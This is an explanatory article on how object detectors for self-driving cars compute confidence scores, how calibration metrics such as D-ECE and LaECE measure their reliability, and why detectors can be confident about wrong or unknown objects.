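# Confidence scores in object detection for self-driving cars: why wrong detections can score high and real pedestrians low

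## How does a detector arrive at a label and a confidence score?

Object detection is the task of finding the objects in an image and naming each one. Driverless cars and cars with driver assistance do this continuously on their camera images. The detecting program, or detector, is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on images that people have labelled by hand. It takes in an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class label, such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The rest of the car's software uses the score to decide which boxes to keep.

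Suppose a detector is processing a street scene at dusk. On the left is a bus shelter with a life-size advertisement of a man, which the detector labels a pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.95. On the right, a woman is about to step out from behind a parked van. Only her head and one shoulder are visible, and the detector labels her a pedestrian with a score of 0.20. It calculates both scores in the same way. The box around the advertisement is a false detection because it matches no real object of its class. The box around the woman is correct, but a common score cutoff would discard it, and she would then count as a miss, meaning a real object with no accepted box.

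### From pixels to candidate boxes

The first part of the network, the backbone, uses convolution to turn the image into a coarser grid of features. A small block of weights, called a filter, slides across the image, and at each position the network computes a weighted sum of the neighbouring pixels. Some filters respond to edges and others to textures, and the network learns their weights during training, as *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (Küppers, 2023) explains for driving systems. After many such layers, each cell of the final grid holds a few hundred numbers that describe one patch of the street.

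Most detectors then lay many candidate boxes over this grid. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) used one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction, so an image of 1000 by 600 pixels became roughly 60 by 40 cells. It centred nine boxes on each cell, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes about 20,000 candidates per image. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, a detector that uses about 100,000. Nearly all of these boxes contain only road, sky or wall. For each box, the network still computes a correction that shifts and stretches the box, and a set of numbers for the classes.

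### From logits to a score

Those class numbers are logits, which can take any value, positive or negative. A higher logit counts in favour of its class. Detectors use one of two functions to convert logits into scores between 0 and 1.

Softmax converts logits into class scores that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Suppose a candidate box has logits of 2 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for background. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The box gets the label "pedestrian" and the confidence score 0.67. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same scores, because only the differences between logits matter. If the pedestrian logit rises from 2 to 5 while the others stay the same, the pedestrian score rises to 0.98.

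The sigmoid function scores each class separately, as 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). The same three logits give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, since sigmoid scores don't have to sum to 1. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, preferred sigmoids because labels can overlap. One box may correctly be both "woman" and "person", and softmax couldn't give both labels a score near 1.

So the same logits give a pedestrian 0.67 in one design and 0.88 in the other. The comparison is a little unfair, because in practice the two designs would produce different logits after training. Both functions accept any numbers and always return values that look like probabilities, whether or not the logits justify reading them that way.

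### Where the score arises in different designs

Faster R-CNN works in two stages. The first gives every candidate box an objectness score, an estimate of whether it holds any object at all, and passes on only the few hundred with the highest scores. The second stage, taken from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), uses the features inside each remaining box to compute a softmax over all the object classes plus one extra class, "background". The confidence score for "pedestrian" is the pedestrian share of that softmax. The objectness score determines which candidates reach the second stage but isn't used to calculate their confidence scores. When Ren and colleagues tested the ranking by keeping 100 candidates at random instead of the top 100, accuracy on a standard test set fell from 55.1% to 44.6%. With 1,000 candidates, random selection made almost no difference, presumably because that many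 boxes cover most objects.

One-stage detectors skip the preselection. The best-known family is YOLO, named after the paper *You Only Look Once* by Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015). Their first version divided the image into 7 by 7 cells with two boxes each, for a total of 98 boxes. For each box, the network output a "confidence", defined as the probability that an object is present multiplied by the expected overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The software then multiplied this by a class probability, so a box with confidence 0.6 and a pedestrian probability of 0.9 would score 0.54. This score combines uncertainty about whether an object is present, how well the box fits and what the object is, and nobody can recover the three from the score alone.

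Later versions of YOLO calculate the score differently, so a 0.6 from the 2015 version and a 0.6 from a 2026 version measure somewhat different things. YOLOv3 kept a separate objectness score but trained it towards 1 for the best-fitting box, however good or poor the fit. YOLOv8, according to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), dropped the preset box shapes and gave the class scores and the box coordinates separate branches of the network. The current models from Ultralytics, the company that publishes YOLOv8, have no separate objectness score in their output. In their usual format, they return 8,400 candidates per image, each with four box coordinates and one score per class.

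A third design uses the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as DETR. The network has a fixed number of slots, more than any normal image has objects, in place of anchors or a dense grid of candidates. Each slot outputs one box and a softmax over the classes plus a "no object" class. The slots exchange information before producing their outputs, which lets the network avoid reporting the same pedestrian twice. DETR was initially weaker than its rivals on small objects, but its descendants are now among the most accurate detectors that run in real time. The largest model in *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) was the first real-time detector to pass 60 points on COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs.

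### Removing duplicates and weak boxes

A detector proposes many candidate boxes for a pedestrian in plain view, and several of them will score high. To keep only one box per person, software has to judge whether two boxes cover the same thing. It uses their overlap, usually written IoU for "intersection over union", which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an overlap of 1. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a predicted box of the same size is 10 pixels too far to the right, the two share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. At 20 pixels too far, it drops to 0.33.

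Non-maximum suppression is the clean-up step built on this measure. For each class, the software

1. takes the box with the highest score and keeps it,
2. deletes every other box whose overlap with it exceeds a set limit,
3. moves to the highest-scoring box still left and repeats.

RetinaNet uses an overlap limit of 0.5. The detector keeps the highest-scoring box to represent the pedestrian, and that box determines where the pedestrian appears to stand, even though another box may fit better. The same rule can also delete the box of a second person standing close behind the first.

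DETR does not need this step, and YOLO26, the 2026 generation from Ultralytics, can also run without it. YOLO26 has two output branches. One produces many boxes per object and needs suppression to remove the duplicates. The other is designed to produce one box per object and returns at most 300 boxes. Skipping suppression lowers accuracy only slightly. Ultralytics lists COCO results of 40.9 to 57.5 points with suppression and 40.1 to 56.9 without it, depending on model size.

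All these designs still need an operating threshold, the score below which the software discards a box. There is no standard value, and the right one depends on the consequences of each kind of error. RetinaNet drops boxes below 0.05 before suppression, mainly to save time. The public demo of Ultralytics' YOLO26 uses 0.25. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) discarded boxes below 0.20 when they tested YOLO and DETR models on stop signs. They add that their thresholds suit their own scenario, and that a car at speed needs a much stricter one than a warehouse robot. The box around the woman behind the van, which scored exactly 0.20, would pass the RetinaNet and stop-sign thresholds but be discarded in the demo. The advertisement, at 0.95, would pass all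 three.

### How training sets the score

Before training, the scores are meaningless. During training, software compares the network's candidates with boxes that people have drawn around the objects in thousands of images (COCO has 118,000 for training). A candidate that overlaps a labelled pedestrian closely enough gets the target 1 for "pedestrian", while one with too little overlap counts as background.

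The overlap that counts as "closely enough" varies. In the first stage of Faster R-CNN, a candidate counts as an object above an overlap of 0.7 and as background below 0.3, and the software ignores those in between. If no candidate reaches 0.7 for some object, the one with the most overlap counts. RetinaNet puts the limits at 0.5 and 0.4. Girshick used 0.5 for objects and took background examples only from boxes with an overlap between 0.1 and 0.5, so a box around a poster with no labelled object nearby would never have served as a background example.

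A loss function then turns each score into a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the score given to the right answer. A real pedestrian scored at 0.95 adds a penalty of 0.05, one scored at 0.67 adds 0.40, and one scored at 0.20 adds 1.61. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty, which raises the scores of matched boxes and lowers the rest.

A detector can give a score of 0.7 even though no single training example has that target. Suppose a thousand candidates produce the same features, and 700 of them match a pedestrian. The network has to give them all the same score, and the average logarithmic loss is lowest when that score is exactly 0.7. This is the best reason for reading a confidence score as a probability, but the argument holds only for the images and the mix of candidates used in training. Girshick trained his detector on a set of boxes in which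 a quarter were objects, a far higher share than among the roughly 2,000 boxes per image that it scored in use.

The argument also holds only for the plain logarithmic loss, which most detectors alter because empty boxes far outnumber those with objects. If all 100,000 RetinaNet candidates started at a score of 0.5, each empty one would add 0.69 to the loss, for a total of about 69,000. The few boxes with real objects would contribute very little by comparison. Lin and colleagues found that training collapsed when it began this way, so they set every candidate's starting score to 0.01, a logit of about −4.6. A RetinaNet score therefore starts near zero and has to be raised by training.

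The focal loss multiplies each penalty by (1 − p)², where p is the score for the right answer. At p = 0.9 this makes the penalty a hundred times smaller, so raising p further on easy cases reduces the total penalty very little. Adding the focal loss raised accuracy on COCO by 2.9 points, but it also changed what the scores mean. For the thousand look-alike candidates above, the score with the lowest focal loss is about 0.58 instead of 0.7, ignoring a second weighting factor that the paper also uses.

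Other detectors make similar adjustments. The first YOLO halved the penalty for confidence in empty boxes, because the many empty cells were overpowering the few with objects. DETR divides the penalty for its "no object" slots by ten. The papers cite stable training and the surplus of background, which are good reasons. But each factor also shifts the scores, and its designers chose it without checking whether boxes scored at 0.8 would be right 80% of the time.

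DETR's matching rule also affects its scores. During training, it pairs each labelled object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing with the lowest total cost. If two slots both produce a good box around the same woman, one gets the target "pedestrian" and the other "no object". A low score on a well-placed box can therefore mean only that another slot is already detecting the same person.

In the first YOLO, Redmon and colleagues trained the confidence of a box to equal its overlap with the true box. An unmistakable pedestrian in a loosely fitting box with an overlap of 0.6 should therefore score about 0.6, and a higher score would be an error. Detectors trained with a plain target of 1 instead push the scores of candidates with overlaps of 0.55 and 0.95 alike towards 1.

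### Counting right and wrong boxes

Researchers test a detector on labelled images it was not trained on. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a labelled object by at least a set amount, commonly 0.5. Precision is the share of accepted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that get a correct accepted box.

Suppose the street from the beginning holds four real pedestrians, and the detector returns five pedestrian boxes but misses one of the four people. The table ranks the boxes by score and gives, at each row, the precision and recall for all boxes down to that row. The last column shows the scores from an imaginary second detector that returns the same boxes in the same order.

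| Rank | Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far | Second detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | no (the advertisement) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 4 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.70 | yes | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.40 | no | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.20 | yes (the woman) | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.51 |

With an operating threshold of 0.25, the software accepts the first four boxes. Two of them are false detections, and the software misses two pedestrians, so precision and recall are both 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would include the woman's box and raise recall to 75%, while a threshold of 0.8 would reduce recall to 25%.

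Precision and recall both change with the threshold, so benchmarks use average precision, which covers every threshold. In its simplest form, it averages the precision at each correct box over all real objects, counting zero for any object without a correct box. Here that is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5 + 0) / 4, or 0.44. Benchmarks smooth the curve a little first, so their figure would be slightly higher. For a whole test set, all the boxes of a class go into one ranked list. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the average precision values for all classes. COCO also averages over a range of overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

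The second detector gives the advertisement 0.55 and the woman 0.51. Its scores hardly differ, but its average precision is also 0.44, because average precision depends on the order of the boxes, not the values of their scores. If the first detector's score for the advertisement dropped from 0.95 to 0.91, average precision would stay the same, because the advertisement would still rank first. If it dropped to 0.45, below the two clear pedestrians, average precision would rise to 0.65. Redmon and Farhadi complained in 2018 that the metric depends only on "per-class rank ordering". They described two hypothetical detectors whose results look very different to a person but which both have a perfect mAP.

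A detector can therefore lead a benchmark even if its scores don't match how often it is right. YOLO26 and RF-DETR find and rank objects well on COCO, but those results don't establish whether their scores are calibrated, meaning that a box scored 0.8 is right eight times in ten. A car's software, however, applies a fixed threshold to the scores. At 0.6, it would accept three boxes from the first detector in the table and none from the second.

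Benchmarks also reward keeping boxes with very low scores, which would be awkward on the road. An extra box ranked last can't lower average precision, and could raise it if the box is correct. RetinaNet, for example, keeps boxes that score above 0.05. A published mAP therefore describes a detector with these low-scoring boxes included.

The standard for counting a detection as "correct" is a bit rough. In the earlier example, a box that sits 20 pixels to one side of a 40-pixel-wide pedestrian has an overlap of 0.33 and counts against the detector twice, as a false detection and as a miss, even though it may be adequate for braking. Redmon and Farhadi cite earlier research in which people found it surprisingly hard to tell an overlap of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye.

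### What the score leaves out

The training labels consist of a class and a box. They don't record whether a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb or waiting behind a fence, so the score doesn't measure danger, and a pedestrian in either position may get 0.9. The score doesn't measure distance either. A faraway person often scores lower because they cover fewer pixels, but a nearby person half hidden by a van can also score low, so the car has to work out distance by other means.

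In most current designs, the score is also a poor guide to how well the box fits, according to *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020). Some detectors do compute information about the fit. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) reports that YOLOv8 and several of its successors assign probabilities to typically 16 possible positions for each side of the box, then take the weighted average. A wide spread of probabilities would suggest that the edge is hard to locate, but the finished box keeps only the average. YOLO26 no longer predicts this spread, to save computation.

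The fourth pedestrian in the table has no box. A confidence score belongs to a box, so this pedestrian has no score, not even a low one. The detector may return the same empty list for an empty street and for a street with one undetected child. Küppers and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to check scores against outcomes using only a detector's finished output. They could compare the scores with precision, because every accepted box has a score and is either right or wrong, but they could not compare them with recall.

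## What would make a confidence score reliable, and how is that measured?

Software can treat confidence scores as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the boxes that score 0.8 are correct, as are 30% of those that score 0.3. The idea is older than machine learning. In 1950, Brier published a way to check weather forecasts that give probabilities.

For a classifier, a program that gives one label to a whole image, the definition is

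P(correct | score = s) = s, for every s between 0 and 1.

The left side is the share of correct answers among all cases that score s. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten cases that all score 0.7. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on them if seven are correct, overconfident if five are, and underconfident if nine are. No trained network can be expected to meet the definition exactly, so researchers measure how far it falls short.

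### From whole images to boxes

A classifier gives one label per image, so its accuracy is easy to calculate. A detector can return any number of boxes, and there is no definite number of places where it correctly returned nothing. Küppers and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with precision. Under their definition, scores are reliable if, for example, 90 of every 100 boxes that score 0.9 are correct.

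A detector's measured calibration depends heavily on how much a predicted box must overlap the true box to count as correct. When Küppers and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on COCO photographs, the average gap between score and precision was 19.2 percentage points with a required overlap of 0.6 and 32.5 points with 0.75. The stricter rule counted many loosely fitting boxes as wrong instead of correct, which made the same scores look more overconfident. A report that a detector is calibrated therefore means little unless it includes the required overlap.

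### The reliability diagram

A continuous score rarely takes the same value twice, so testers sort boxes into bins with similar scores, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin, they calculate the average score and the precision. A reliability diagram plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the precision on the vertical axis. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

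Lane recommends plotting each point at the average score of its bin rather than at the middle of the bin, which can mislead when most of the scores are near one end. Points from bins with few boxes are also unreliable. If 100 boxes each have a 90% chance of being correct, the number correct will typically differ from 90 by about three. With only ten such boxes, the measured accuracy could easily be 80% or 100%.

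### One number for the error

To compare detectors, researchers usually reduce the diagram to one number, the detection expected calibration error, or D-ECE. It is the average gap between score and precision, with each bin weighted by its number of boxes:

D-ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |precision_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b, N is the total number of boxes, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose a detector returns 200 pedestrian boxes that fall into two bins.

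| Boxes | Average score | Correct | Precision | Gap | Contribution to D-ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.90 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10, overconfident | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10, underconfident | 0.05 |

The D-ECE is 0.10, or 10%. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so the result doesn't show that the detector is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. Overconfidence makes a car more likely to brake for objects that aren't there, while underconfidence makes it more likely to fail to respond to people.

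The result also depends on how the boxes are divided into bins. If the tester put all 200 boxes into one bin, the average score would be 0.70 and the precision 140 out of 200, also 0.70, so the error would be zero. Testers use more than one bin, but they haven't agreed on how many. Küppers and colleagues used 20 when they looked at scores alone. Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, used 15, and Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, used 10. Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, avoid bins. For each box, they estimate the precision from all the other boxes, giving more weight to those with similar scores. This removes the arbitrary edges between bins, but the tester still has to choose how quickly the weight decreases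 as the difference in scores grows.

### Pedestrians who never got a box

Suppose the test images also contain 50 pedestrians for whom the detector returned no box. If the 140 correct boxes cover 140 different people, recall drops from 100% to 74%. The D-ECE is still 0.10, because a missed pedestrian has no score and therefore belongs to no bin.

Conde and colleagues confirmed this on real output. They kept adding misses to the results of a YOLOv5 detector on COCO until the added misses equalled the original number of correct boxes, false detections and misses combined. The D-ECE didn't change. When they added noise and blur to the images instead, the D-ECE rose slightly at first and then fell as the images got worse, so a tester looking only at the D-ECE could conclude that heavy blur improves a detector.

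They call agreement among the returned boxes "local" calibration and propose a stricter "global" version, which counts a real object without a box as an object with a score of zero. One of their measures adds up squared errors, as Brier's did. A correct box that scores p adds (1 − p)², a false detection that scores p adds p², and a miss adds 1. If the boxes in the example score exactly 0.9 and 0.5, the total is 42. The 50 missed pedestrians raise it to 92.

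This better summarizes what can go wrong on a road, but it no longer measures calibration alone. With perfectly calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the 200 boxes would still total 40 points. Only 2 of the 42 points come from miscalibration, and the rest come from the detector's inability to separate right boxes from wrong ones. Conde and colleagues also object that the D-ECE rises a little when they add correct boxes with scores between 0.8 and 1, which any user would welcome. That objection is weaker, because such boxes score 0.9 on average and are always right, so they are underconfident.

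In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) calculated the D-ECE of several DETR-type detectors while raising the operating threshold step by step from 0 to 1. Because D-ECE leaves out missed objects, it was lowest close to 1, where almost no boxes remained. An engineer who chose the threshold with the lowest D-ECE would keep a few excellent boxes but leave most pedestrians undetected.

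Their own measure, the object-level calibration error, averages over real objects instead of boxes. For each object, it compares the true class with the average scores of all boxes that overlap the object enough, and an object with no such box gets an error of 1. The best threshold by this measure was about 0.3 for one detector and about 0.5 for another. But the measure only includes boxes that overlap a real object, so the bus-shelter advertisement from the earlier example, which scored 0.95 as a pedestrian, would add nothing to the error. A car has to avoid both false detections and missed pedestrians, so neither measure is enough by itself.

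### Should the score also reflect how well the box fits?

D-ECE treats every box above the required overlap as equally correct. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) argue that this ignores localisation, which is half of the detector's job. Two detectors can have the same precision even if one draws much better boxes. Their localisation-aware calibration error, LaECE, compares the average score in each bin with precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. They calculate it for each class, then average over the classes.

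Kuzucu and colleagues removed the minimum overlap in their measure, LaECE0. The score should then equal the average overlap, where a box that matches no object counts as zero. They illustrate the difference with two cars in a street scene, whose boxes overlap the true ones by 0.74 and 0.48. The table gives the best score under each measure if each box is judged by itself.

| Measure | Car with overlap 0.74 | Car with overlap 0.48 |
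| --- | --- | --- |
| D-ECE, required overlap 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| LaECE, required overlap 0.5 | 0.74 | 0 |
| LaECE0 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The second car shows why they dropped the minimum. The car is real but its box is mediocre, and under both D-ECE and LaECE the best score for it is zero, which the rest of the software would take to mean that nothing is there. The table is a bit unfair to D-ECE, which doesn't require scores of 0 and 1. D-ECE is also zero when ten boxes score 0.8 and eight are correct.

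Whether a detector's scores count as too high or too low can depend on the measure. Suppose the correct boxes among the 200 above have an average overlap of 0.75. Under LaECE, the target score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 for the boxes that score 0.9, and 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 for those that score 0.5. The second group, which was underconfident under D-ECE, is slightly overconfident under LaECE, and the total error rises from 0.10 to 0.175. If each wrong box also covers part of an otherwise undetected pedestrian, with an overlap of 0.3, the LaECE0 targets are 0.66 and 0.57. The second group is then underconfident again, and the total error is 0.155.

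This happens with real detectors too. Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted the scores of Deformable DETR, a faster-training descendant of DETR, to lower its D-ECE on COCO. D-ECE fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, but LaECE rose from 13.2% to 16.3%, because one score can't equal both the chance that a pedestrian is there and that chance multiplied by the quality of the box.

Whether a car needs D-ECE or LaECE depends on what its software does with the score. D-ECE with a fairly low required overlap seems better suited to deciding whether anyone is in the road at all. How well the box fits matters for working out where the person stands, but a single score that combines fit with how often the detections are right is hard to use. A LaECE-calibrated score of 0.6 could describe boxes that are always right with an overlap of 0.6, or boxes that are right 80% of the time with an overlap of 0.75.

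Averaging over several required overlaps, as COCO does for average precision, doesn't solve this. Popordanoska and colleagues average their calibration errors over ten required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. Kuzucu and colleagues point out that the first car's box, at 0.74, is correct under five of them and wrong under the other five. On its own, the box adds an error of 0.5 whatever its score.

### Why published figures can mislead

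Detectors tend to return many more boxes than there are objects, and most of the boxes score near zero. Oksuz and colleagues counted an average of 86.4 boxes per COCO image from a detector called ATSS, compared with 7.3 real objects. The low-scoring boxes are nearly always wrong, so their scores are almost perfectly calibrated and lower the average error. If the 200 boxes in the example came with 800 more that had an average score of 0.01 and were all wrong, D-ECE would fall from 0.10 to 0.028, even though the original 200 would be no better calibrated.

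To demonstrate this, Oksuz and colleagues padded detectors' output with one-pixel dummy boxes, each with a score of exactly zero. LaECE improved as they added more, while average precision stayed the same. *Beyond ECE* (2026) criticizes the equivalent measure for classifiers on the same grounds, because most cases are at low confidence, where errors are least dangerous, and these dominate the average and hide what happens near 1. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which tests models on medical pulse signals, instead describes outputs that cluster towards high confidence. A detector without a cutoff clearly produces mostly low-confidence outputs.

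Researchers usually deal with this by discarding low-scoring boxes before measuring, most often those below 0.30. But a cutoff of 0.30 falls at a different point in each detector's output. Kuzucu and colleagues showed this by comparing five detectors on COCO over the whole range of cutoffs. RS R-CNN, which is trained mainly to rank correct boxes above wrong ones and tends to give high scores, had the worst D-ECE of the five at a cutoff of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. The cutoff also affects comparisons of calibration methods. One method did best at 0.30 but worse than a simpler one at every other cutoff they tried.

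A fixed cutoff also distorts accuracy figures. When boxes scoring below 0.50 were removed, RS R-CNN appeared to beat Deformable DETR by about 10 points of average precision. Without that cutoff, Deformable DETR led 44.1 to 42.4. Papers that use the 0.30 convention avoid this by calculating average precision on up to 100 boxes per image and D-ECE only on those scoring above 0.30. The two figures therefore describe different sets of boxes, though a car would use only one set.

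Kuzucu and colleagues instead use held-out images to choose a separate confidence cutoff for each detector. They pick the cutoff with the lowest localisation-recall-precision error, which combines false detections, misses and loose boxes into one number. In earlier tests by Oksuz and colleagues, this gave cutoffs of about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, leaving both with around six boxes per image. This makes comparison fairer, but the error measure weights a missed pedestrian and a false one equally, and a carmaker might want to weight them differently.

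Averaging over all classes can also hide opposite errors. Suppose 900 car boxes and 100 pedestrian boxes all score 0.8. If 750 of the cars and 50 of the pedestrians are correct, the overall precision is 80% and the D-ECE is zero, even though the score is slightly too low for cars and far too high for pedestrians. Calculating the error for each class and then averaging, as LaECE does, prevents these errors from cancelling out. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which studies detectors that draw boxes in three dimensions, averages both D-ECE and LaECE by class so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Judging the scores for pedestrians still requires the pedestrian figure by itself.

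Calibration errors in different parts of the image also cancel in this way. Küppers and colleagues found that calibration error grew towards the edges, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement often first appears. In their simulated example, a correction that used both the score and the box's position gave visibly better scores across the image than one that used only the score, but its overall error was higher, at 2.2% against 1.1%.

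They therefore defined a fuller D-ECE that also groups boxes by horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. With five bins for each of these and for the score, there are 3,125 groups, and many are almost empty even with a large test set. Küppers and colleagues left out any group with fewer than eight boxes. Lane notes that this discards a significant part of the data and so biases the result. Unusual boxes are the most likely to be discarded, though they may be the ones of interest for a self-driving car.

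Better measures exist, but none has become standard. Lane counts 82 calibration measures, with about ten new ones a year recently, and concludes that each has advantages under certain conditions. For detectors, a published D-ECE is hard to interpret without the required overlap, the confidence cutoff, the number of bins and the recall at that cutoff. A high D-ECE is still a bad sign, but a low one may reflect good scores, many empty boxes, or a cutoff that removed everything difficult.

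### Good calibration doesn't mean good ranking

A detector can be perfectly calibrated even when its scores are nearly useless for telling correct boxes from wrong ones. If all 200 boxes in the earlier example scored 0.7, the D-ECE would be zero, because 140 of them, or 70%, are correct. But a threshold could then only keep all the boxes or discard them all. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers, which can reach zero calibration error without having learned anything about individual cases.

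The original scores of 0.9 and 0.5 were miscalibrated but informative, since boxes in the higher group were right more often. The sum of squared errors reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate the two groups. It is 42 for the original scores and also 42 if every box scores 0.7, which doesn't distinguish the groups. It is 40 for calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.6, which match each group's precision and keep the groups apart.

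The reverse failure occurred in the previous section, where two detectors had the same average precision despite very different scores. *Beyond ECE* proves a similar result for another common ranking measure, the area under the curve (AUC). Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUC unchanged, so AUC contains no information about calibration. A car needs both good ranking and good calibration, because ranking determines how many false detections it must accept to find a given share of pedestrians, and calibration determines whether a detection at a threshold of 0.6 has the 60% chance of being correct that its engineers expect.

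### What a calibrated 0.8 means for one pedestrian

If a detector is perfectly calibrated, seven in ten of the boxes it scores at 0.7 are correct, but the score doesn't establish whether any particular box is. Lane explains that because a single case is either right or wrong, a score of 0.7 will always be off, by 0.3 if the case is correct and by 0.7 if it isn't, and that only a score of 0 or 1 could match a single outcome exactly.

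A calibrated detector should be wrong about 5 of every 100 boxes it scores at 0.95. The man in the bus shelter advertisement could be one of those errors, so his score doesn't prove that the detector is miscalibrated. To show overconfidence, a tester would have to collect many boxes scored near 0.95 and find that clearly fewer than 95% were correct. Similarly, if the scores are calibrated, one in five boxes scored at 0.20 contains a real pedestrian, so the woman behind the van, at 0.20, isn't evidence of underconfidence. At that rate, a threshold of 0.25 discards 20 real pedestrians with every 100 such boxes.

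How often boxes with a given score are correct also depends on which boxes the evaluator groups together. Boxes that the same detector scores at 0.20 may be correct 20% of the time over a whole test set, but 40% of the time when they sit beside a parked van and 5% of the time when they sit on a shop window. The woman's box belongs to both the whole test set and the parked-van group, but the calibrated score reflects only the average over the whole set, for the kinds of street that happened to be in the test images.

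## Why can a detector be highly confident and wrong?

Even a perfectly calibrated detector occasionally gives a wrong detection a high score. But some objects cause a high-scoring error every time a car passes them, and some training choices raise the scores of both correct and incorrect boxes.

### Objects outside the class list

A detector can assign only the classes its developers trained it on. A street detector typically has about ten, including car, truck, pedestrian and bicycle. Suppose someone drives a ride-on mower out of a driveway. None of the labels is correct, but the network still computes a logit for every class, and softmax still converts the logits into scores that add up to 1. If the wheels and the seated driver produce a high logit for "motorcycle", the detector may label the mower a motorcycle with a score of 0.9. If no object class gets a high logit, "background" gets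 the highest score and the car's software receives no box.

In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) show a giraffe that a detector labelled a horse with a score of 0.96. They compared the network's features inside that box with the average features of each known class, then ranked the result against detections of known objects in boxes of similar size. The giraffe was more typical than only about 0.2% of those detections, while a real horse was more typical than 92% of them. The network's features therefore contained evidence that the giraffe was unusual, but the class score doesn't use that evidence. They took the features from the end of the backbone because training doesn't reward later layers for preserving what distinguishes unknown objects from known ones.

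The effect is most extreme in classifiers that have no background class. In *Probabilistic Approach for Road-Users Detection*, Melotti, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained six networks to sort cropped images into cars, cyclists and pedestrians. All six did this well. But for a patch of vegetation, every network gave one class between 91.5% and 99.98%, when a sensible output would have been about a third for each. Seated people, trees and poles, which were also missing from the training classes, often got high scores too. This test is harsher than a detector's usual task, because a detector can classify a region as background.

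Detectors often draw no box around objects from classes they weren't trained on. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) took a Faster R-CNN trained on 20 everyday classes and tested it on photographs that contained only other objects. Before any filtering for unknown objects, the detector put a known label on about 45% of those that resembled a known class, as a zebra resembles a horse, and on about 21% of less similar objects. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 models trained on street images put a known label on only about 5% of unknown objects. In one set of photographs, the street-trained Faster R-CNN drew no boxes in 59% of the images.

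Those were everyday photographs, and a street detector may do better or worse with objects lying on a road. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained a detector on ordinary street classes and counted how many real obstacles it put a box around, whatever the label. The detector boxed 142 of 557 obstacles in one test set (25.5%) and 553 of 1,928 in another (28.7%). All of those boxes had the wrong label, because none of the detector's classes fit the obstacles. In a third set, made of unusual scenes collected from the web, it boxed 445 of 731 objects but also returned 6,772 boxes that matched none of them. Some of these may have been correct boxes around ordinary cars, since the test counted every box as a detection of an unknown object.

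A box assigned the wrong class doesn't necessarily have a high score. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) compared the scores that an unmodified Deformable DETR gave to known objects, unknown objects and background. They used 890 photographs in which they had labelled 1,853 unknown objects, and measured how far, on average, one set of scores would have to move to match another. The distance from background was 0.53 for known objects but only 0.13 for unknown objects, so most unknown objects scored about as low as background.

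*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) found the same with Faster R-CNN and DETR. Both gave "background" a high probability on photographs of unknown objects. The paper gives the example of a flock of sheep crossing in front of a car whose detector was trained only on traffic. The car couldn't distinguish the flock from an empty road, even with the full set of class probabilities. This is also a confident error, though the car receives no confidence score for it.

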